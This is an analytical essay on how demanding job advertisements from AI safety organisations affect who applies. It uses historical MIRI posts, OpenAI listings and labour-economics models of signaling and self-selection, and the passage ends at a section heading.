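# How demanding recruitment messages shape who enters AI safety work

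## What AI safety employers tell applicants

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour its developers did not intend. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, study how training shapes a model's behaviour, build safeguards and advise governments. Their employers include AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which run safety teams alongside the teams that make their models more capable. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate the companies' models, and some governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Fellowships such as MATS give newcomers a few months of supervised research, after which many look for permanent jobs.

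Some AI safety employers have asked applicants for rare brilliance or a lifetime's devotion, or have warned that the work will be stressful. Others have urged readers who doubt themselves to apply anyway. A demanding message is recruitment text that stresses high requirements, exceptional talent, strong competition or hardship. Employers who write one usually hope that unsuitable people will rule themselves out. Critics suspect that the people who do so are often able but modest, and that some of those who stay are merely confident. The dispute matters beyond the people put off, because a safety organisation relies on its staff's judgement to decide what is dangerous.

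### From advertisement to hire

People who see a job advertisement decide for themselves whether to apply, which economists call self-selection. The employer cannot see directly which people in the resulting applicant pool can do the job, so it tries to work this out from CVs, test tasks, interviews and trial periods. These are all forms of screening. An advertisement can also be a form of screening if its wording changes who applies.

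A reader deciding whether to apply compares their self-assessment, which is their estimate of their own ability for the job, with the perceived bar, which is the level of ability they believe the employer requires. The real bar may be lower or higher. Self-assurance is how high a person's self-assessment is, whether or not their ability supports it. A person is qualified if they meet the employer's real requirement on something measurable, such as a test score. A qualified person may decide not to apply because they underrate themselves or overrate the bar.

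A hypothetical example shows why employers find this hard to notice. Suppose 1,000 people read an advertisement and 200 of them are qualified. One hundred apply, 40 of them qualified, and the employer hires two. The hiring manager may well be pleased, because 40% of the applicants are qualified, compared with 20% of the readers. But 160 qualified people didn't apply. The manager can't tell from the applications whether the 40 who did were the best of the 200, an ordinary sample of them, or the ones who thought most highly of themselves.

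Researchers can measure how a job advertisement's wording affects who applies by running a field experiment. They write two versions of the advertisement, randomly assign which one real job-seekers see, and compare the people who apply. Random assignment matters because advertisements that differ in tone usually differ in many other ways, including the job, the pay, the year and how well known the employer is. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI safety advertisements. The evidence below comes from the wording of the field's own texts and from what individual readers wrote about them. It shows what employers asked for and how some people reacted, but not how many people a given sentence deterred.

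### Four kinds of demanding message

The most ordinary demanding message is a long list of qualifications, which every skilled occupation uses. OpenAI published one in December 2025 in *Head of Preparedness*, a job listing for the executive in charge of assessing whether its models could contribute to catastrophic harm. OpenAI wanted deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related area, experience with rigorous evaluations of complex systems, and a record of managing technical teams or leading projects across several teams. Desirable extras included threat modelling, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

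Readers can check some of these requirements against their own experience, such as whether they have managed a technical team. But OpenAI also wanted someone "comfortable making clear, high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty", and two people with identical careers could answer differently because one is readier to use the word "comfortable". They could also disagree about how much expertise counts as "deep". The same list can therefore sort readers partly by what they have done and partly by how they see themselves, and self-assurance matters more when the wording is vaguer.

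The best-known examples of AI safety employers asking applicants for exceptional brilliance come from the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute aimed to create Friendly AI, a superhuman AI that would reliably benefit humanity. Around 2002 or 2003, Yudkowsky wrote a web page called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". A seed AI is a program that can improve its own design. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), by the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman, reproduces several passages from the page. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that some tasks might separate cleanly from the deep problems, which would leave "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses", though he expected very tight competition even for those.

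He wrote that much of the page was there "for the express purpose of scaring people away", although he also believed it to be true. The people he would eventually hire did not need to read it all, because for them "a hint was enough". He was relying on self-selection, assuming that the right people would recognise themselves and stay, whatever effect the page had on everyone else.

While talking to machine-learning researchers in 2017, Kaufman met one who cited the page as obviously the work of a crank and had a low opinion of everything connected with Yudkowsky. Kaufman himself first took the page for a parody. In another passage, Yudkowsky had said he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", a remark likely to put off such researchers. This is weak evidence, since it is one researcher's reaction about fourteen years after the page went up. Still, it suggests that such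 an advertisement can lose able people who don't doubt their own ability, because they conclude that the employer is not serious. When Kaufman asked about the page, Yudkowsky compared his view of it to a scientist's view of an old paper that the field has moved past, which falls short of a retraction.

The institute returned to the theme on 6 June 2012, when its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser, 2012) on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had started. Muehlhauser called the people he wanted "superhero mathematicians". They had to be highly intelligent and especially good at mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because the team would have to create a great deal of new mathematics. The IMO, or International Mathematical Olympiad, is an annual contest for top secondary-school students. He also wanted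 recruits to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risks of AI. He thought the number of people on Earth who met all of these conditions "may be very close to 0".

He proposed training such people. The institute would first find candidates with enough mathematical ability, since that seemed the hardest trait to teach, and then train them in rationality and AI risk. It would concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, choose the most trustworthy and determined of those, try them out for three months and keep the best.

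Muehlhauser's post was aimed at donors at least as much as recruits. He wrote it as part of a series on how to "purchase" AI risk reduction, and he pointed out that all of these steps cost money. A description of superheroes may do more for a fundraising appeal than for a job advertisement. The institute's supporters could read something similar in *So You Want to Save the World*, an introductory essay on the same forum, which said that the world needed mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers, and that most other people could help best by giving money. By the following year the institute had taken its new name, and Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion of using technical research to attract "higher-g thinkers" (*g* is psychologists' symbol for general intelligence), which would make the demanding nature of the work itself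 a recruiting tool.

A shorter, more recent example came from Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever launched with two partners in 2024. The company announced that it was assembling a "lean, cracked team of the world's best engineers and researchers", and followed this with an appeal to readers that began "If that's you". ("Cracked" is slang for extraordinarily skilled.) The founders named no degree, test score, publication record or number of years, so the decision to apply depended on whether readers were willing to count themselves among the best in the world. Some people have good outside evidence of this, such as rival job offers or a widely used result. A strong researcher early in a career has much less, so their decision must depend more on temperament. The company presumably also approaches people directly, in which case the public statement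 matters most for those it has not already heard of.

The same statement also demanded total commitment. Safe Superintelligence wanted people who would focus on its single goal "and nothing else", and it offered them the chance to do "your life's work". In 2012, Muehlhauser had given a practical reason for wanting commitment, which was that a team member who left for a hedge fund or Google would take potentially dangerous knowledge with them. If that is right, commitment is a real requirement of the job, and an employer that didn't mention it would be misleading applicants.

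A commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that this demand for deep commitment conflicted with his request for open-mindedness. In the commenter's view, a highly rational person would think that reducing AI risk was probably the best thing to work on, but would remain fairly uncertain and ready to change their mind. Such a person might rule themselves out if they read "deeply committed" literally. The commenter also wanted recruits who strongly suspect that every idea has flaws, and these people may well suspect flaws in themselves too. The comment is not evidence about actual recruits, but it does show that the traits in a demanding message can conflict, so asking for more of one trait may attract fewer people who have another.

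Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised the Head of Preparedness job on X on 27 December 2025. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that Altman warned it would be "a stressful job" and that the new executive would face difficult work almost immediately. Altman also said the work included helping defenders use advanced cyber capabilities while keeping attackers from doing so, and gaining confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. He asked readers who wanted to help with this work to consider applying.

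Unlike a demand for brilliance, a warning like Altman's prompts readers to judge whether they want the life that comes with the job, rather than whether they can do it. In practice the two judgements overlap, because coping with stress is a matter of ability as well as taste, and people rely on self-assessment to decide whether they can. The large salary also gives people a reason to apply that has nothing to do with either judgement. The warning can still be useful, since people who would hate the work are better off learning that beforehand, but whether such warnings select well is a separate empirical question.

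A careful applicant also had to weigh the job's recent history. Rogelberg noted that in 2024 OpenAI had moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a role centred on AI reasoning. OpenAI has since closed the listing. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team in July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described the reported move as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Another OpenAI advertisement for the team, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, calls it a critical research group and describes the work as "urgent, fast-paced". A hardship warning covers only what an employer foresees and chooses to mention. Advertisements seldom mention uncertainty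 about a team's future, though it may put off some careful people more than long hours would.

### The 2012 argument about medals and luck

Much of the long discussion of Muehlhauser's post was about the olympiad. One reader asked why the institute was so attached to it, arguing that plenty of capable students never enter such contests and that concentrating on medallists would leave fewer than 500 potential recruits a year. This reader had won a medal at an international science olympiad after nearly missing the first round through procrastination, and remembered the questions as quite easy. Muehlhauser answered that he had specified medal-winning *level*, not medals. He invited people to name better predictors of raw mathematical ability than the olympiad, the Putnam (a contest for undergraduates in North America) and a top SAT mathematics score at an early age. Someone proposed original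 research, but others replied that hardly any young people have done any, and that an adviser may deserve much of the credit when they have.

That defence has some merit. Standardised contests are widely available, and one participant thought they produced fewer false positives than almost any other early indicator. But "medal-winning level" without the medal is a much vaguer standard than the medal itself, because people who never competed, or who came close, have to guess whether they were good enough to win one.

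A medallist with ties to the institute then described himself as "a very marginal IMO medalist" and said that people much like him would have missed a medal in most of the ways the contest could have turned out. Another reader asked what evidence he had for that, and said that ability and apparent ego seemed negatively correlated among the people they had met. The reader gave the example of a man at a party who said he was not much of a coder and who left university the next semester to become chief technology officer of a highly technical start-up.

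The institute had been telling people to send an email if they had done well on the Putnam. The reader guessed that a large fraction of those who did well would put it down to "pure luck" and would not think the invitation meant them. The reader called this impostor syndrome, the habit of doubting one's own real achievements, and suggested that the institute might do better to collect details of everyone who thought they might want to work on Friendly AI, "no matter how untalented", and judge their competence itself. Failing that, it could publish a score above which people should definitely get in touch, however lucky they felt.

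The evidence in this exchange is one person's acquaintances and a guess. The medallist may also have been showing good judgement rather than false modesty, since luck does affect contest results and somebody has to finish just above the cut-off. The proposals are better than the evidence, though, because each removes a different part of the difficulty. Collecting names takes the decision away from the applicant but gives the employer more work. Publishing a score threshold leaves the decision with the applicant but makes it a matter of fact. A modest person and a boastful one with the same mark will answer "Did you do well?" differently, but both can give the same answer to "Did you score above 40?"

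Readers of the institute's companion post on recruitment, Muehlhauser's *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), were meanwhile interpreting it in the way the critic had worried about. A 20-year-old who was good at mathematics and already persuaded about AI risk wrote that he wanted to be a researcher but had little to show for himself, and asked how he could find out whether he was good enough. A second reader replied that he had been about to post nearly the same question. Muehlhauser thanked the student and gave him an address to write to. This offered the individual judgement the critic had recommended, but only to someone who had already spoken up.

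Two other misunderstandings in that thread show how easily readers can misjudge a recruiter's actual requirements. The post said that the institute was looking for young talent, and one reader asked whether it would turn away Edward Witten, one of the world's most eminent physicists, because he was 60. The answer was that it obviously would not. Another reader asked how to learn whether he was qualified to get involved, and Muehlhauser told him that the institute needed plenty of help besides elite young mathematicians and computer scientists. A bystander took this to mean that Muehlhauser had judged the man not to be elite, and complained that professors do not tell students they are too stupid to contribute. Muehlhauser had not meant that, but after so much talk of elite talent, some readers took a friendly general remark as a judgment of ability.

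### Messages that tell doubters to apply

The institute had tried the opposite approach some years earlier. In December 2009 Anna Salamon, who worked there, invited people to stay at its house in California as visiting fellows, with room, board and, if necessary, airfare paid. In Salamon (2009), *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, she wrote that more than one brilliant and capable person had held back from contacting the institute because they were unsure they were good enough. She asked such people to send an email and added, "Let us be the one to say 'no'." She also reasoned that losing a capable applicant would be much worse than having to glance at an extra application.

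She argues that encouraging a doubtful reader to apply is worthwhile if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost of reading one more application, *V* is the gain from finding a capable person whom the employer would otherwise have missed, and *p* is the chance that the reader is such a person and that the employer notices. If *c* were $20 in staff time and *V* were $100,000, both invented figures, encouraging the reader would be worthwhile as long as *p* was above 1 in 5,000.

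This calculation can go wrong in two ways. The chance *p* depends partly on how well the employer recognises ability, and someone rushing through many applications will recognise less of it. And *c* is small only while somebody has time to spare. Salamon said early on that 19 people had emailed in response to the call. When one of them asked how long a reply would take, she apologised that she had not yet answered many of them, and an applicant who wrote on 10 January was still waiting when he posted to ask about it. Large AI companies must receive far more than 19 emails. An employer that encourages doubters to apply, but lacks the staff to read their applications, loses capable people during review instead of before they apply.

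Salamon made her call welcoming without lowering her standards. She wanted people who could get things done, seriously aspired to rationality and cared passionately about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Below these three requirements she listed fourteen optional strengths, and she told readers that they did not need them all. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was one, but readers who felt they lacked it could offer others, such as management experience, legal training, web design or reliability with mundane tasks. An earlier invitation from the institute, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, had likewise listed brilliance as one of several traits, any of which would do. The 2009 list ended with "cognitive diversity", by which Salamon meant any way of differing from the typical LessWrong reader that made a person more likely to notice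 what the others were missing.

She could be stern too, telling readers that the timidity that keeps capable people from writing "destroys the world, by failing to save it". This reassures readers about their ability while raising the moral stakes of staying silent, and it may have appealed most to people who already felt responsible for the outcome.

Several people replied that the seed AI page had discouraged them. One said it had "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'". A second had thought the institute had a use only for donors, genius programmers and a few lesser programmers, and reported applying that same day. A third said that he and almost everyone he had discussed it with outside the institute had the same impression. Elsewhere on the forum, another reader recalled reading on the page that anyone below an absurdly high IQ should do nothing except send money, then conceded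 that he had added the IQ figure himself. Yudkowsky replied in Salamon's thread that the page had described the final team of programmers, not every kind of work at the institute, and agreed that it needed updating. He also said that Salamon could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

These comments are the closest thing to direct evidence on how a demanding AI safety message affected its readers, but they support only the conclusion that the page put people off roles it was never meant to describe. Nobody knows whether it put off anyone who could have been a seed AI programmer, because nobody tested the commenters against that bar. The sample also excludes people who had left for good, since everyone in it was still reading the institute's forum years later. The most encouraging account came from a Swedish software developer who had attended the previous summer. His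 biggest worry beforehand had been that he was nowhere near talented enough, but he went anyway, worked on several projects and returned for a second stay. He said his main regret was having lurked for so long before getting in touch.

The institute took the same approach the following spring, when *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) told readers not to be intimidated and to err on the side of applying. Such encouragement has since become common in the field's job advertisements. Anthropic's listings in the mid-2020s, for instance, encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every qualification. A standard line like this can appear below a long and forbidding list of qualifications, leaving readers to decide which of the two the employer means.

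The difference between the people who answered Salamon and those who answered Yudkowsky may not be due to the wording, because the two were offering different things. Salamon was offering a few weeks in a shared house to people with almost any useful skill, while Yudkowsky was describing a handful of places on a team that he believed would decide the future of humanity. His forbidding page and her welcoming one might each have been right for its purpose.

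The two approaches differ because of a factual disagreement about how able people respond. Yudkowsky expected them to recognize themselves from a hint, so he thought a frightening page would not deter anyone he needed. Salamon reported that some able people had looked at the institute and decided they were not good enough, and the 2012 critic suspected that the most able were especially prone to do so. Each may be right about some readers. Whether a demanding message selects for ability or only for self-assurance depends on which reaction is more common among people near the employer's hiring bar.

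## When a demanding advertisement selects for ability and when for self-assurance

Discouraging applicants is a sensible way to choose between them only if it discourages unsuitable people more than suitable ones. Economists worked out in the 1970s that, roughly, a deterrent sorts people by ability if it is less of a burden on able people than on everyone else. A hard entrance exam does this because strong candidates need less effort to prepare for it. It is much less obvious that a forbidding paragraph in an advertisement sorts people by ability.

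### Costs that fall more lightly on the able

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer facing two groups of workers. Workers in one group produce 1 unit of value each and workers in the other produce 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Workers can buy education, which in this example adds nothing to what they produce. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones half that, counting psychic costs as well as money.

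Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they get without studying, so they don't study. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do. The employer can then tell the groups apart by their education, and any threshold between 1 and 2 would work equally well. If education cost both groups the same, the sorting would disappear because both would make the same choice.

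In Spence's model, raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't improve the sorting and only makes the productive workers study more for the same pay. Spence also concluded that a requirement can persist even when it doesn't help employers tell workers apart, if everyone meets it because they expect to earn less otherwise. An employer's beliefs can also drive some people out of a market, and the employer then never gets the experience that would correct those beliefs. An employer who thinks that anyone frightened off by its advertisement wasn't good enough is in this position.

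There is good evidence that effort can sort people as Spence described. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 price cut, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Once a language model could write a tailored proposal in seconds, tailoring stopped predicting success. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, similarly found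 that after an AI cover-letter tool appeared on the same platform, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% and employers turned to work histories.

The proposals were informative only while writing them took work. A call for geniuses was never informative in that way, because reading it takes everyone the same half-minute. The extra deterrent is mostly psychological, such as the embarrassment of a likely rejection or the thought of hours wasted on a hopeless application. It is weaker for people who think they are good, whether or not they are.

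Employers can also design an offer so that applicants sort themselves. *Self-Selection and Turnover in the Labor Market* (Salop and Salop, 1976) applied this idea to firms that want workers who will stay. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 less than its rivals in the first year and $5,000 more in every later year. Someone who leaves after a year loses $10,000 by joining, and someone who stays for five years gains $10,000, so the firm doesn't have to ask applicants about their plans.

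This works because people have a fair idea of how long they mean to stay. *Solving the Adverse Selection Problem*, Bonanno's teaching note on paying workers by output, explicitly assumes that workers know their own type, which is why self-selection solves the firm's problem. People who have never done safety research can't know their type in this sense. A reader who wrongly decides not to apply may also never discover the mistake, whereas a worker who misjudges a pay scheme finds out from the first few pay packets.

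*Labor Market Signaling and Self-Confidence* (Santos-Pinto, 2011) extends Spence's model to workers who misjudge their own ability. Some able workers wrongly believe that education will be as hard for them as for the less able, so they don't get it. Some less able workers make the opposite mistake and do get it. The paper's condition for education to still work as a signal simplifies to a requirement that the fraction of able workers who underrate themselves plus the fraction of less able workers who overrate themselves not exceed 1. If the fractions are 40% and 30%, then 60% of able workers and 30% of the others get the education, and an employer is right to prefer educated applicants. If they are 60% and 50%, only 40% of able workers get it, against 50% of the others, and an employer who still preferred educated applicants would be favouring the less able group.

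### The decision to apply

Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, write a reader's decision as an inequality. A reader who is indifferent to risk applies if

P·A₁ + (1 − P)·A₀ − c ≥ A

where P is the chance the reader thinks they have of getting the job, A₁ is the value to them of applying and getting it, A₀ is the value of applying and failing, c is their cost of applying, and A is the value of not applying at all. Rejection often leaves people where they were, so that A₀ equals A. The rule then becomes P ≥ c/(A₁ − A). In words, apply if your chance is at least the cost of applying divided by what you would gain from the job.

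Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* applies the same kind of rule with realistic figures. Pivotal, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, estimated that it would accept about 3.5% of applicants and that most people would need two to four hours to apply. One of its fictional applicants is an undergraduate who sees the application as a stretch and puts the chance of success at 2%. The fellowship is worth £7,500 to the student in money and £8,000 in other benefits, and the alternative is £3,000 of part-time work, so getting in would be a gain of £12,500. A 2% chance of that gain is worth £250, and applying takes £80 worth of time. Pivotal adds £10 for what the student would learn even if rejected. On these figures, the student should apply if the chance of success is above about 0.6%.

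Another of Pivotal's fictional applicants is an early-career professional who has a £16,000 alternative and whose time is worth more than the student's. An ordinary fellowship place would leave the professional only £1,500 better off, so a three-hour application makes sense only if the chance of getting in is above about 11%. If the professional initially put that chance at 15%, a message that halved both applicants' estimates would deter the professional but not the student.

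According to Coffman and colleagues, readers are more likely to apply the further their self-assessment exceeds the bar they perceive, so a mistake about either can keep a qualified person away. If a job requires a score of 70 on some test, a reader who would score 75 stays away if she thinks she would score 65, or if she correctly predicts her score but thinks the job requires 80. A man who would score 65 applies if he thinks he would score 75, or if he thinks the job requires only 60.

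An employer who describes the job can correct a woman's belief about the score it requires, but not her belief about the score she would get. Printing "70" in the advertisement brings her in if she thought the job required 80. If she thinks she would score 65, the number won't bring her in and may convince her that she was right to stay away.

Able people do underestimate themselves. *Confidence and College Applications* (Hakimov, Schmacker and Terrier, 2022) measured the confidence of more than 2,000 applicants to French colleges. The best female students and the best students from poorer families underestimated their rank in the grade distribution, compared with male students and students from better-off families. More confident students applied to and got into more prestigious colleges. These students had been receiving marks for years, so they had more evidence of their ability than most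 people considering a first job in AI safety.

Vague wording probably makes such mistakes worse. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa, 2020) reviews psychological research on overplacement, which means ranking yourself too high relative to other people. People overplace themselves more when the skill in question is loosely defined, and in experiments those who overplace themselves are more willing to enter contests that reward relative performance. An appeal to "the world's best" leaves the skill loosely defined and also sets up a contest.

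### A model of the applicant pool

A simple model, invented for illustration and not an estimate for any real employer, shows how much depends on the accuracy of self-assessment. Suppose that everyone who reads an advertisement has an ability *a* and a self-assessment *s*. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and the correlation between them is *r*. Self-assessment ranks people by ability perfectly if *r* is 1 and is unrelated to ability if *r* is 0. People apply if *s* is above a cutoff *k*, and a more demanding message raises *k*. The top half of readers by self-assessment apply when *k* is 0, but only the top tenth apply when *k* is 1.28.

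The applicants' average self-assessment is λ(*k*) = φ(*k*)/(1 − Φ(*k*)), where φ(*k*) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and Φ(*k*) is the fraction of people below it. This average is 0.80 if the top half apply and 1.75 if only the top tenth do. On average, ability is *r* points higher for each extra point of self-assessment, so the applicants' average ability is *r*·λ(*k*).

Among people with a given ability *a*, self-assessments average *r*·*a*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). Each person therefore applies with probability Φ((*r*·*a* − *k*)/√(1 − *r*²)).

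| Correlation *r* | Who applies, by self-assessment | Applicants' average ability | Chance that someone at the 99th percentile of ability applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Top half | 0.24 | 77% |
| 0.3 | Top tenth | 0.53 | 27% |
| 0.7 | Top half | 0.56 | 99% |
| 0.7 | Top tenth | 1.23 | 69% |

The demanding message more than doubles the applicants' average ability whichever value *r* takes. But if *r* is 0.3, nearly three-quarters of the people at the 99th percentile no longer apply, and even if *r* is 0.7, almost a third don't.

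In the model, applicants also overrate their ability by an average of (1 − *r*)·λ(*k*). If *r* is 0.3, moving from the top half to the top tenth raises this excess from 0.56 to 1.23 standard deviations, while average ability rises only from 0.24 to 0.53. If *r* is 0.7, the excess rises from 0.24 to 0.53 and average ability from 0.56 to 1.23. A demanding message therefore selects for both ability and unsupported self-assurance, and it adds more unsupported self-assurance than ability whenever *r* is below 0.5.

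Suppose the readers come from two groups of equal size and equal ability, but one group, the modest one, rates itself 0.3 standard deviations lower. The modest group makes up 43% of the applicants when the cutoff is 0, 36% when it is 1.28 and 32% when it is 2. These shares don't depend on *r*. They fall as the cutoff rises because the modest group in effect faces a cutoff 0.3 higher than the other group's, and on a bell curve that extra 0.3 excludes a larger fraction of the people who would otherwise apply when the cutoff is higher.

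For the same reason, the modest people who do apply are more able on average. At the cutoff of 1.28, their average ability is 0.60 against 0.53 for the other group if *r* is 0.3, and 1.40 against 1.23 if *r* is 0.7. An employer that gets few but unusually good applicants from some group therefore has reason to suspect that its advertisement is discouraging others in that group, though there are other possible explanations, such as the group already having better jobs.

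The model oversimplifies by assuming that *r* is the same at every level of ability. If the ablest people are especially likely to attribute their results to luck, as one reader suspected of people who did well on the Putnam, the losses at the top would be larger than in the table. The losses would be smaller if people who have done outstanding work generally know it.

### What later tests can repair

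An employer's tests can screen out unsuitable people who apply, but they can't recover good candidates whom the advertisement deterred from applying. Alonso (2014), in *Recruitment and Selection in Organizations*, analysed a model similar to the one above, in which job-seekers have a noisy private idea of how well they would suit a firm and the firm then gives them a noisy interview. The firm gains a good employee only through what he calls a "double detection", in which the person decides to apply and the interviewers then recognise how good they are.

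Multiplying these two chances gives the chance that a person both applies and passes the test. Suppose the test passes 80% of people at the 99th percentile. If *r* is 0.3, such a person's chance of doing both is 61% when the top half apply and 22% when only the top tenth do. A perfect test would raise the 22% only to 27%, because the other 73% of these people don't apply.

An employer can correct for a mild advertisement more easily than for a forbidding one. If it attracts too many weak applicants, it can reject them, though this takes some effort. To reach able people who ruled themselves out, it has to find them some other way, such as asking its staff for names or approaching people directly. These methods work best for people who are already well known, and less well for students nobody has heard of.

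### When putting people off still pays

Rejecting weak applicants can take a lot of work, though, and a demanding message may be worth using if it avoids enough of that work. Suppose 1,000 people read the advertisement, and ten of them are in the top 1% by ability. A mild version brings 500 applications and a demanding one brings 100, so the demanding version leaves the employer 400 fewer to review. If *r* is 0.3, about eight of the ten top people apply to the mild version and about three to the demanding one. If *r* is 0.7, nearly all ten apply to the mild version and about eight to the demanding one.

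If reviewing an application costs $20, the demanding version saves $8,000. That is $1,600 for each top candidate lost if *r* is 0.3, and $4,000 if *r* is 0.7. Reviewing an application might instead cost $500 if a senior researcher has to mark a long trial task. The demanding version then saves $200,000, which is $40,000 for each top candidate lost if *r* is 0.3, and $100,000 if *r* is 0.7. An employer that would gain $100,000 from each top candidate should therefore use the mild advertisement in the first three cases, and would break even in the fourth.

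These figures slightly understate the case for the demanding version. The employer won't recognise every top candidate who applies, and if it has only two vacancies, it has little use for the eighth-best applicant. Alonso likewise found that a firm that has to pay for its interviews wants fewer applicants. But the employer doesn't have to give all 500 people the expensive test. A short computer-marked exercise would remove many of them for much less than $500 each.

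The case for deterrence is also stronger when the employer's test is unreliable. Suppose that *r* is 0.3 and that the test passes 80% of the top 1% and 5% of everyone else. About 31 of the 500 applicants to the mild advertisement pass, and 21% of those are top candidates. About seven of the 100 applicants to the demanding one pass, and 33% of those are top candidates. An employer that picked at random from those who passed would be more likely to hire a top candidate with the demanding advertisement, even though self-assessment is a poor guide to ability here.

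But if the employer gives a second test to everyone who passed the first, and it is equally accurate with independent errors, the proportions rise to 81% and 89%. The mild advertisement then leaves about five top candidates to choose from, compared with about two for the demanding one. Setting 31 more tests seems a small amount of extra work for that gain.

Alonso reached a more general version of this result. Even when job-seekers can apply with almost no effort or expense, the firm in his model would prefer that only some of them apply. Its interview is imperfect, so the firm benefits from knowing that an applicant thought their chances were good enough to apply. This probably matters more now than when he wrote, because tailored applications have declined and an employer with 500 applications has one less way of telling them apart.

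Deterrence does the least harm among people who know how good they are. In Alonso's extreme case, job-seekers judge themselves very precisely and interviews are very noisy, so the firm could hire everyone who applied without interviewing them. Experienced engineers considering a job much like their last one may come fairly close to judging themselves that precisely. The 20-year-old who asked Muehlhauser's readers how he could find out whether he was good enough knew far less about his own ability.

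An employer can partly check whether a demanding advertisement selects for ability by tracking the share of applicants who pass its test. *Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026) studied changes in pay contracts, not in wording, but its reasoning should carry over to anything that makes applying more or less attractive. A better offer improves the mix of recruits only if it increases the number of able applicants by a larger percentage than the number of weak ones. By the same logic, a deterrent improves the mix only if it reduces the number of able applicants by a smaller percentage. The employer can't count either group directly, but if able people are more likely to pass its test, the pass rate will rise when the mix improves and fall when it gets worse.

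In the example above, about 6% of applicants pass the first test with the mild advertisement and 7% with the demanding one, so the demanding advertisement improves the mix of applicants. This comparison is valid only if both groups take the same test with the same pass mark. It also doesn't measure how many top candidates apply, since the pass rate rises even though five of the eight are no longer in the pool.

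A deterrent can also worsen the mix of applicants. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis show that this depends on people's outside options, the alternatives open to them. Pivotal's professional needs a far higher chance of success than its undergraduate for applying to be worthwhile, because the professional has more to give up. If abler readers tend to have better jobs, a message that lowers everyone's estimate of their chances may deter the ablest first. *The Selection of Talent* reports that applying for a job in Ethiopia cost abler jobseekers more, the reverse of Spence's condition.

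### An accurate bar and an inflated one

An employer can raise the perceived bar by describing the real one or by exaggerating it. Suppose that anyone in the top half of readers by ability could do a job, and that people apply if they rate themselves above the advertised bar. If the employer advertises the real bar, 75% of qualified readers apply when *r*, the correlation between self-rated and actual ability, is 0.7, and 60% apply when it is 0.3. If the employer claims that the job needs someone in the top tenth, only 19% and 14% of qualified readers apply. The proportion of applicants who are qualified rises from 75% to 95% in the first case and from 60% to 71% in the second. The hiring manager can see that a higher proportion of applicants are qualified, but has no way of seeing how many qualified readers were put off.

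Some jobs do need someone in the top tenth, and an advertisement that truthfully says so will still deter many qualified readers. Fewer than half of them will apply when *r* is 0.7, and only about a fifth when *r* is 0.3, because the rest underrate themselves. The rest are also too strict about when to apply. People who are unsure of their ability should be willing to apply even if they rate themselves some way below the bar, provided that applying takes little effort and they value the job highly. The employer can help by stating the other facts readers need for the inequality, such as how long the application takes and what proportion of applicants succeed.

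Stating the bar in a form that readers can check, like the published score threshold that Muehlhauser's critic proposed, helps even more. Few people know whether they are in the top tenth of machine-learning engineers, but most can tell whether they have trained a model from scratch or solved a sample problem in an hour. Such a criterion in effect raises *r*. Its value depends on how relevant it is to the job, because a checkable but irrelevant requirement would deter people just as effectively.

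Coffman and colleagues expected clearer information about the bar to discourage unqualified people who had underestimated it and encourage qualified people who had overestimated it. In their experiments, later published as *Whether to Apply*, clearer information encouraged qualified women to apply and had mixed effects on men.

Employers may still have a selfish reason to stay vague. In Alonso's model, a firm sometimes loses by telling job-seekers more about the work. This happens when job-seekers know little about how well they would fit, most of them would make good employees, and most already apply. Given a little more information, some of them then conclude from weak evidence that they would do better elsewhere.

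Exaggerating the requirements is harder to defend. People who know that employers exaggerate will discount the stated requirements, while more literal readers won't, so an exaggerated advertisement selects people partly by how much they trust what they read. Readers may also stop believing an employer that often exaggerates, even when its requirements are real.

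## Experiments that changed the stated requirements

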